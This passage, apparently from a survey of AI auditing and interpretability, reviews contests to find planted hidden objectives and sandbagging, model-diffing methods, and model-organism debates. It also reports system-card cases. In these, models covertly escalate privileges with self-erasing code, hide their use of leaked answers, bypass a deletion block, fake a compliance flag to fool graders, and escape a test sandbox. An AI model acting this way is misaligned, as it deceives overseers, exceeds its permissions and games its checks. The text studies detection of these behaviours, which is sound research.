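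Many arithmetic errors were already familiar, and researchers have predicted some new ones from rules about outputs. *The Lookahead Limitation* proposes the rule that models look only one column ahead for a carry. This implies that they should get worse as they add more numbers at once, because the carries can be larger. It also implies that Llama 3 should have the same limit, although it might have been expected to look further ahead because it reads digits in groups of three. Llama 3's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when looking one column ahead was not enough. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) instead starts from a hypothesis about the mechanism, that attention becomes imprecise when a prompt contains many similar items. It derives a formula for the error rate that agrees with the observed rates on several tasks, but this tests the hypothesis only through the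 models' outputs.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, connect such errors to internal activity more directly. They describe the carry as a continuous quantity inside the model that must cross a threshold before the next digit changes. In their account, random variation sometimes pushes it to the wrong side of that threshold. This would fit the finding in *AI-rithmetic* that carry errors in some, but not all, models resemble independent coin flips. *Close enough?* (2026) raises the question of whether the same explanation works for multiplication in small models, and proposes internal experiments as a next step.

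A check based on the internal account of carries can detect and correct errors while the model is answering. It therefore identifies individual mistakes on new sums, which an explanation fitted only to known mistakes might not do. A calculator does this more reliably for addition, so such a check would be more valuable on tasks where nobody has an independent way to get the answer.

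## Contests to find planted behaviours in language models

There is normally no list of a language model's hidden flaws to check an audit against, so if auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. Researchers who have planted a behaviour know what there is to find, so they can give the same model to investigators with different tools and count how many succeed with each. This lets them measure whether a tester without access to the internals would have missed the flaw.

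Some planted behaviours are hidden aims. Suppose a chatbot is meant to suggest recipes that suit the cook, but instead suggests the ones it predicts an automatic grader will score highly. A decent grader mostly rewards good recipes, so the two methods usually give the same answer. But if the grader wrongly gives extra marks for chocolate, the chatbot will suggest adding it to dishes where it doesn't belong, such as omelettes. The hidden aim is therefore a wrong algorithm, just as grass detection is.

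### Four teams and one hidden aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest to find an aim that researchers had trained into a language model. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as people would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not practised on. The behaviours these errors reward have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

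Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the model and a sample of its training data succeeded, but the fourth team failed, as it could only query the model as an ordinary user would.

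The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and the data, and the fourth team had neither, so the result doesn't show that internal analysis beats testing. The decisive evidence was in a very small part of the data, the documents about reward models. A team that found these documents could read the list of errors there or ask the model what it knew about them.

Internal analysis helped the best-performing team find the documents with one researcher in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, and found one that was most active on text about reward-model errors. Anthropic then entered the same sentence into an ordinary search program that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and the program found the documents just as well. An investigator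 with the data but no access to the model's internals could therefore have found them too.

The sparse autoencoder did better when the investigator started from a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. Searching the data for the recipe's text only brings up other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is useful evidence about the cause, though the investigator could already see the chocolate in the recipe. Anthropic says that its work doesn't settle whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice, and it advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

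### Fifty-six models and an automatic investigator

People who know the answer to such a contest can't take part again, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of one.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with particular subjects or users, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it and by training on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of further training, one stronger than the other, to keep the models from revealing the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Without this further training, the contest would have been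 too easy, because document-trained models revealed their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts. The stronger kind reduced this to about 2%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and set that model's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

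Five of the tools used the model's internals. Three were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which turns activity from partway through the network into the words the network would predict if it stopped there. The other two used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activity, to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

Three black-box tools got the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. With prefilling, the investigator wrote the beginning of the reply and the model continued it. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message. With text completion, the model continued plain text outside any conversation. Each also had an assisted version, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. The last tool supplied reports from Petri, an automatic auditing program.

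The table gives average success rates for some of the configurations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | No | 51.6% |
| None (default agent) | No | 35.5% |
| Petri reports | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

These figures come from a later version of the paper. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported similar figures of about 37% for the default agent and over 50% for the best tools. Without the second model's help, the three black-box tools scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

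Most of the black-box tools' advantage came from the document-trained models. On these, assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour has learned to continue such documents, so it isn't surprising that text completion reveals so much. This gives no reason to expect the same success with a flaw that no document describes.

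The effect of the internal tools also depended on the type of model. On document-trained models with the weaker training, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on the others. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

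### Where an extra tool made the difference

Internal tools had their clearest success with opposition to AI regulation, a behaviour in which the model expresses scepticism when the conversation turns to specific legislation. According to the March announcement, agents with an activation oracle identified this behaviour in 88% of runs on one type of model, compared with 0% for the default agent.

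In the later text, the oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 runs and the default agent in 1 of 16. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised the agent's count to 8 of 16. It showed the agent features related to AI governance and regulation, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious. This is a strong result compared with ordinary chat, because internal evidence pointed to the flaw and new behaviour confirmed it. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so a well-equipped tester would not have missed the flaw. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to refine their tools, so all of these figures may be somewhat too high.

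Another planted behaviour was to give uniformly positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. Among the internal and black-box tools, only user sampling helped the agent find this. This black-box tool makes the model write the user's part of a conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the assisted version, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations.

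This partly solves the problem of the ear tag numbered 4471, where a tester has no reason to try the right input. Here the trigger appeared in the model's own output, so nobody had to look at its activations. This was possible because the model's training included text from or about the people who set off the behaviour, and a language model can generate such text. A cow classifier doesn't generate text, so the same method couldn't reveal the number on the ear tag.

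Ordinary chat was enough to find several behaviours, including flattery and self-promotion. A tool that was worse on average could still be better at finding a particular flaw. Agents with Petri's reports found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but they found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

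A tool can produce a good clue without helping the agent to find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often underused their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, they never tried it. Some document-trained models had behaviours that assisted text completion reliably revealed, but agents with the unassisted version succeeded on these models in only about 15% of runs. When agents used prefilling, they tended to start the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.

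Misleading evidence also wasted the agents' time. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as the default agent. In half of those runs, the agent asked about ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised.

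Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model hard-coded the answers to a programming problem's test cases so that an impossible problem would seem solved. The sparse autoencoder produced a good clue, features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coded answers. They made a similar mistake with black-box evidence. When Petri's reports described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agents concluded that it was flattering the user.

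The results therefore measure an investigator and a tool together. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the internal tools, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a better investigator might also get more out of ordinary chat, so finding out whether internal tools are worth having will require rerunning both comparisons with that investigator.

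### Comparing a model with what it was before

The tools in the original benchmark worked on one model at a time. Developers usually have the version of a model from before its last stage of training, and several later methods compare the two versions to find what changed.

One of them compares weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* starts by subtracting the original model's weights from the altered model's. Any table of such differences, ΔW, is a sum of simple patterns in order of strength,

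ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where σ₁ is the largest strength. In the AuditBench models, the first pattern was often much stronger than the rest. The method keeps only that pattern, adds it to the original model and asks the resulting model whether it has any unusual habits. The idea is that the strongest pattern may contain the planted behaviour and the weaker ones the training against admitting it, though nobody has verified this.

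GPT-5, acting as the investigator, then read the answers and made ten guesses. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which used Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. The method suits models with a single planted behaviour. The openly released copy of the 2025 contest's model has dozens of them, and keeping one pattern revealed nothing. Keeping three revealed three of the biases and led the investigator to suspect reward models.

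*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested the same weight method against a black-box method, which did about as well. The black-box method amplifies differences between two models' output scores, which brings up words that the altered model favours but rarely writes. It could also work without the original model by using another reference.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also compare output scores. They run both versions of a model on ordinary web text and, for every possible next word v after a passage x, calculate

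Δ(v, x) = (altered model's score for v) − (original model's score for v).

One method counts which words most often appear among those whose scores increase most. A model trained on invented facts about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in passages unrelated to food, without ever writing the word. The method's list contained more relevant words than one from a method based on differences in internal activity, and an AI agent that received it made better guesses about the training. On models with planted biases, a single pass produced words related to more than a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) likewise found that a language model comparing two models' outputs did about as well as a sparse-autoencoder method, and usually described the differences more abstractly.

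Some of these methods fall between behavioural testing and internal analysis. Comparing scores requires more access than a chatbot's users have, but it doesn't require interpreting internal activity. The weight method changes the model's internals and then relies on the altered model's answers, so it doesn't require understanding how the behaviour arises.

### Training as a way of finding out

Further training can also reveal a hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter also worked on models with behaviours absent from its training. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the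 best internal one. The later AuditBench text gives 58.0% for assisted text completion, so the adapter's lead over the best black-box tool may be only one percentage point.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how easily a model learns a behaviour. They train it on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but allow only a small share p of its adjustable weights to change. They divide the resulting behaviour score by the score after training with all of those weights:

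R = (score with share p) / (score with every weight).

A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to display it openly, so it should have a higher R than a model without the behaviour.

In one experiment, the planted behaviours appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten black-box attacks drew out the bad behaviour about equally often from these models and from clean ones. Training 5% of the weights distinguished the model with the planted behaviour from its clean counterpart in every pair. The comparison is a little unfair to testers, because none of the ten attacks varied what the instructions said about review. A tester who had thought of that would have seen the behaviour. But auditors can't think of every condition, and with the training method they need examples of the behaviour but don't need to know what triggers it.

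The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using examples on related subjects instead of the planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose these seven because the models had clearly shown their planted behaviour beforehand. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Finding the aim without the training data

The 2025 contest did not test an investigator who had access to the model's internals but not its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* automated the contest with an agent that used chat, data analysis and tools for inspecting the model's internals. The agent solved the contest in 13% of runs, or 42% when an outer program pooled the findings of many runs. Success still depended on the training data. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about reward models,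 but not with one trained on other text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with their natural language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in sentences. They trained it on general text that didn't include the documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use various combinations of chat, the autoencoder's descriptions, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

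Agents that could only chat with the model and read the descriptions sometimes won. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this without access to the data. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and read the descriptions of the model's activity during the reply. Some of these descriptions called the chocolate an example of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not help. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

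This comes closer than anything else in these contests to internal analysis finding what testing misses. Internal activity pointed to the hidden aim, and the researchers knew from the model's training that the aim was real. A copy of the model provides some evidence that black-box methods would have struggled. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 and tried two methods that get a model to write outside its usual role. These revealed almost nothing in the copy, although they had revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model.

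Several details limit the result. The descriptions helped the agent explain the model's odd habits but did not significantly increase the number it found, and many of the habits were visible in ordinary chat. The researchers had also changed the grading rules so that evidence from internal activity could count as proof of what the model knew. That is reasonable, because the older rules gave such evidence too little credit, but it means the contest tested explaining behaviour as much as detecting it. The choice of layer also mattered, since a version trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

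Access to the right data remained very effective. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the documents, did well without the descriptions and no better with them. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse because they assumed that the fault came from a later stage and looked there, but the descriptions did help them.

Other tools had mixed results on the Llama copy. Sheshadri, Gupta and their co-workers found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active both where the model exploited a bias and on the documents about reward models. But it was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, and they aren't sure it would have helped an auditor. With the adapter of Shenoy and colleagues, the copy stated 16 of its 52 biases, up from 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

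### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also have an ability and not show it in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This reverses the usual problem, because the model gives wrong answers and testers have to work out whether it could have given right ones. Sandbagging matters in tests of dangerous abilities because a low score makes a model look safe.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to work out which ones did. In the first phase, the second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It identified one of the underperforming models but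 missed the other, and it wrongly flagged all three honest models. It therefore classified one model correctly, whereas labelling all five honest would have classified three correctly.

The false alarms came mainly from the black-box methods. Harmless oddities in the honest models looked suspicious, and the team gave them too much weight. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one underperforming model across many tests. But they also gave false alarms, and the team found it hard to tell which results to trust.

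In the second phase, the team could train the models further. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. The team classified two of the five models correctly. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, recommends such training to remove underperformance, even where it can't identify which models were underperforming.

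The internals were therefore more informative than the transcripts in this contest, but not informative enough for the team to win. After the teams learned the answers, they tried sparse autoencoders and other probes, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues caution that success after learning the answers isn't strong evidence that the team could have won. Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on the two underperforming models, which reported something like underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models without the behaviour. The difference is a real signal, but an auditor with one model and no comparison group would have trouble interpreting the 33.0% rate.

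### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

All of these results are about planted flaws. Researchers call models with planted flaws "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. If planting makes a flaw unusually easy or hard to find, the contests' success rates may not apply to flaws that arise on their own. The comparison between methods could also be wrong if planting helps one kind of tool more than another.

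There is good evidence that planting a behaviour can make internal analysis too easy. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activity even on the first few words of unrelated text, and that the change reveals the subject. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and may leave no such obvious trace. Mixing ordinary text into the training weakens the trace, and Kocher and colleagues found that their rival activity-based method did badly in these harder cases. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 54 small models using seven training methods, some of them closer to how developers train models. They found that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools work.

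Planting may also make black-box testing too easy. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that researchers need artificial examples of misbehaviour because they can't find natural ones with black-box methods. But they check that a planted behaviour is present by observing it from the outside, so the models in the contests are easier to catch by testing than the ones that matter most. On this view, the lead of black-box tools on AuditBench is little evidence of how they would perform on a model that is good at hiding its misbehaviour.

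The argument is sound for models that behave well whenever anyone might be checking. It is weaker for ordinary shortcuts, which don't depend on whether anyone is checking. It also doesn't show that internal tools would work on models that hide their behaviour. Internal tools did worse on average than ordinary chat on the AuditBench models with the stronger training against confession, which are perhaps the benchmark's closest examples of a model that hides well.

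Planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones in some respects. Taylor and colleagues note that their opponents trained the underperformance directly into the models. A model that underperformed strategically without such training might have to reason about when to do it, and auditors could look for that reasoning. But such a model might also adapt when someone tries to draw out its abilities. The contest imitates a dishonest developer fairly well, but it may not imitate an accident in training.

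*Your model organisms might be fried* warns that training a flaw into a model may also damage it in ways its makers don't notice, and a tool might then detect the damage instead of the flaw. *On model organisms* compares the AuditBench models to animals that biologists have given a disease, and says they are probably not very representative of a model that became deceptive naturally. Llama 3.3 also had quirks before any were planted, so an agent could lose a round for correctly reporting one of those.

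It is easy to excuse a tool's failure by calling the test model unrealistic. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that compare two models and do better than single-model auditors when the change is subtle. The agents missed a planted secret behaviour, and the post argues that the model was at fault. That may be right, but it requires separate evidence that the model doesn't really have the behaviour.

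There are also reasons to take the contests seriously. Real chatbots flatter their users, partly because reward models score flattery highly, so the aim Anthropic planted is an exaggerated form of a known problem. The model extended that aim to errors it had not been trained to exploit, as a natural aim would presumably extend to new situations. Contests can also include deliberately difficult cases. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models that researchers make as difficult as possible, models that show how a flaw might arise in realistic training, and models that simply have a flaw because someone put it there. A tool that fails on the last kind has a problem even if the flaw is unnatural.

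A tool that works on planted flaws also needs testing on natural ones, and Kane and colleagues have begun to do this. Alibaba's model Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. The researchers trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of this and of two behaviours that nobody had seen in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. The method therefore picked out a natural flaw, though other researchers had already found it by running a large automatic search for prompts that bring it out.

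## Internal readings of language models before release

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each model it releases. Its 2026 cards describe what researchers found when they looked inside models whose flaws nobody had planted. The researchers mainly used sparse autoencoders, the verbalisers of natural language autoencoders, and steering, which they used to add or suppress patterns of activity.

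Anthropic's staff chose which cases to publish, and many of them involve early versions of the models. Each case comes with a transcript of what the model wrote and did, usually including the reasoning it wrote before acting, so internal analysis deserves credit only for what it adds to the transcript.

### An exploit that erased itself

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking, describes a case of apparent concealment. An early version, working as a coding agent inside Anthropic, needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit. After a long search, it found that code inserted into a configuration file would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. It also made the code disable itself after running. A comment in the code gave the innocent explanation that this would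 keep later comparisons of the files clean.

The reason is plausible on its own, but while the model ran the clean-up commands, sparse-autoencoder features for strategic manipulation were active and the verbaliser produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was also active when the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

The comment would hardly have reassured anyone who read the rest of the transcript, in which the model got around its permissions and called its own method "sneaky". The internal readings address a narrower question, whether the model cleaned up for tidiness or concealment. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the concealment features to see whether the model would then leave its code in place. A tester could have investigated the same question without internal readings by rerunning the session and adding only a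 message from the user approving the workaround. Concealment would then have no purpose, but clean file comparisons would still be useful.

In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error, writing in its visible reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The transcript alone proves this cover-up. The internal tools added the finding that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, from which Anthropic infers that it came across the answer by accident. But a missing feature is weak evidence. In a different transcript, the verbaliser's output mentioned a grader at about 10% of the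 points examined, yet the sparse autoencoder had no clear feature for graders.

A developer also needs to know how often a model hides such things, which a behavioural test can measure. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards), researchers set coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user.

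### Causes of reckless actions

Mythos Preview sometimes took unauthorised destructive steps, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Besides reading the model's internal activity, Anthropic's researchers took real coding sessions, cut each one off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue from there. The earlier version was less likely to do damage when it reasoned first.

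They then steered the model with patterns for emotions. Patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Patterns for frustration, paranoia, and a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. Without steering, the model's internal activity before a destructive action also tended towards the positive emotions.

Probably few testers would have guessed that calm makes a model more reckless, and the interventions support that finding well. But the flaw was visible in the sessions. The most practical lesson, that deliberation helps, also came from comparing the model's continuations, which requires no access to its internals.

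Another experiment shows that steering a feature in only one direction can mislead. A user had asked the model for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing this feature made the model stick to ordinary methods. Strengthening it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. An investigator who had only suppressed the feature would have concluded that it encourages the search, while one who had only strengthened it would have concluded the opposite.

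### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests only when it detects signs of a test. It would pass every test it recognised, so ordinary testing would struggle to reveal that it uses a wrong algorithm. If the model writes that it suspects a test, anyone reading the transcript can see this. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how often a model suspects a test without writing it down.

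They looked at automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model invents a situation and plays the user. They first removed the audits whose set-up mentioned testing or monitoring. Then they ran the verbaliser at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns, and a language model judged whether the verbaliser's description presented the situation as a test.

The verbaliser detected awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model wrote nothing about a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. About 29% of separate conversations contained some unspoken awareness. To check for false positives, the researchers applied the same method to 465 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic and found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%.

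In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and the user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser's reading of its internal state included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The transcript contains no sign that the model saw the request as a test, so the internal reading added information, though a model can recognise a test and still refuse for the reasons it gives.

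To see whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed three patterns, which represented recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour in the audits rose moderately but stayed below the normal rate for two earlier Claude models. The rise came mainly from the model cooperating more with users who wanted help to do harm. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Suppressing patterns with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving, had smaller effects or none that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

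Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again one model with different safeguards, reports weaker evidence. This time the researchers suppressed the patterns at a tenth of the earlier strength. Suppressing the pattern for behaving differently when observed was the only intervention that clearly reduced talk of testing and increased misbehaviour. The meaningless patterns changed misbehaviour by a comparable or smaller amount, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reduced awareness. Suppression can also have side effects, since other researchers had found that one of the patterns for testing may affect how friendly and conversational the model is.

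It is also unclear what the readings measure. For Mythos 5, the researchers compared the verbaliser with probes and with asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation was artificial. All three scores were higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. The probe scores were about the same for audits based on real coding sessions as for real work, so an auditor who had only the probes would have thought those audits realistic. The other two scores were markedly higher for the audits than for real work.

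Asking the model whether it is being tested requires no access to its internals, and this method also indicated a lot of awareness. However, Anthropic warns that the question can prompt a suspicion the model didn't have. A tester could instead make the same request in an artificial setting and a realistic one, and compare what the model does. This checks directly whether good behaviour depends on the setting, but it fails if the model recognises both settings as tests, which is a real danger. In results included in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that all the models it compared could distinguish its evaluations from real use when prompted to.

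Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't require a convincing imitation of real use, so it is one of the better uses for internal tools, provided that researchers can do it without changing much else.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

A model in training may learn to please its grader instead of doing the task properly. This would be a version of the aim Anthropic planted for its 2025 contest, but one that arose without being planted.

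Anthropic describes one suggestive case from the training of Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros (small programs that automate steps), but it used them anyway and set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The verbaliser's output described this as a signal to "potential checkers" and a trick, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Any reviewer could have seen the false label in the code. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model wrote, but a tester could investigate this by telling the model that only a person, or only a program, would check the file.

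The study of Mythos 5 was more systematic, although it used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one. Researchers sorted coding tasks from the model's training by the risk that it could exploit a language-model grader. They ran the verbaliser at 50 random points in each transcript, and another model judged from the resulting descriptions whether the transcript contained unspoken awareness of a grader. The second model classed this awareness as nominal if the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, and as exploitative if they included reasoning about how to satisfy it.

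Unspoken awareness was common in some of these tasks, especially the high-risk ones. Most of it was nominal, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only in the high-risk tasks. Both kinds increased during training, the nominal kind by more. Probes supported the verbaliser's results, but the researchers couldn't measure the awareness with sparse autoencoders. A black-box monitor, which searched the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines that weren't in the task, also detected an increase but flagged far fewer transcripts.

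The researchers then suppressed the awareness in a sample of the high-risk tasks and counted how often the model, in its text for users, flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or declared that it had followed the instructions. All three became less frequent, and graders of the model's behaviour gave it lower scores. The code itself seemed to change little, though the researchers didn't measure this.

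In this case an intervention confirmed the finding, as required, and the verbaliser was the main source of evidence. It is less clear that an informed tester would have missed the problem, because the habits are visible in the model's messages and a tester could check whether they depend on the setting. The researchers did this by rewriting training prompts to look more like real use. The habits and the scores both fell, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also encourage the habits. Changing the prompts would have revealed the dependence on setting without any internal work. The internal work identified one of the causes, which a tester might have suspected but could not have isolated so directly.

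Models also mention graders openly. For the September 2026 card, a language model searched transcripts from the training of Mythos 5.1 for written reasoning about a grader, excluding prompts that mentioned one. At the start of this stage of training, it found such reasoning in most of the longer coding tasks. The rate was about 5% in tasks that train honesty, harmlessness and similar behaviour. Opus 5 mentioned graders about as often as Mythos 5.1 on matched coding tasks. These figures can't be compared with those for unspoken awareness in Mythos 5, because the models, tasks and measures differ. But they mean an investigator can now learn a good deal about this problem by reading transcripts alone.

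### Transcripts that monitors had already flagged

For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the natural language autoencoder to an AI investigator and had it look for differences between the internal readings and what the model wrote. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning. In those cases, internal analysis could not have found the problem first, though it might still explain it.

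While checking expenses, Opus 5 identified a receipt that broke two overlapping rules, so charging for both would count it twice. Its reasoning included a plan to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the verbaliser's text included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. Comparing the reasoning with the report would have revealed the omission, so the internal reading added only a possible motive. A tester could check that motive by stating in the prompt that the company's accountant will rely on the total.

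In a second case, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, but then bypassed the block. Just before it did, the verbaliser's output described the user as having approved the action, although the user had not. This output is more informative than the transcript because a model that wrongly assumes it has permission needs a different fix from one that ignores the lack of it. Anthropic doesn't report an experiment to confirm the reading. The obvious one would be to add a sentence saying that the user has not approved any deletion and see whether the model still goes ahead.

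A reading from Mythos 5 would be just as easy to check. The model was asked to search a collection of papers thoroughly, but it stopped after one search and wrote that there was nothing relevant. The verbaliser's text mentioned running out of tokens, although a counter in the prompt showed 2.43 million left. If the model stopped for that reason, removing the counter or changing its number should affect how soon it stops.

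The investigator also found transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the internal reading suggested that it had already decided to. Readers of the transcript would take the reasoning at face value. A tester could check whether the reasoning affected the action by replacing it with an argument for the opposite choice and seeing whether the action changes. In another transcript, an early version of the model claimed to have run simulations of a game when it had no way to run code. The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, but the verbaliser's description of an invented experiment suggests that the model wasn't merely confused.

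Some of the more serious discoveries about Mythos 5.1 came from observing its behaviour. During training, reviewers noticed that some tasks presented a login screen but no password, and rewarded the model for guessing one. In a new test with such screens, the model tried to guess the login details every time and took more extreme measures in about 20% of runs. Anthropic then found that around half of its computer-use training environments encouraged cheating or made it easy, and removed them from later training.

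An outside partner found that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had escaped the restrictions of a test environment and read files it should not have been able to reach. A search of older records showed that Fable 5 had done the same thing, which Anthropic's own evaluations had missed.

### A test of the reading tools on natural behaviour

None of these cases establishes how much the readings add on average, because researchers rarely gave the same question to someone who had only the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. Its researchers came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and included developers of two of the three tools tested, so they had little reason to want the tools to fail.

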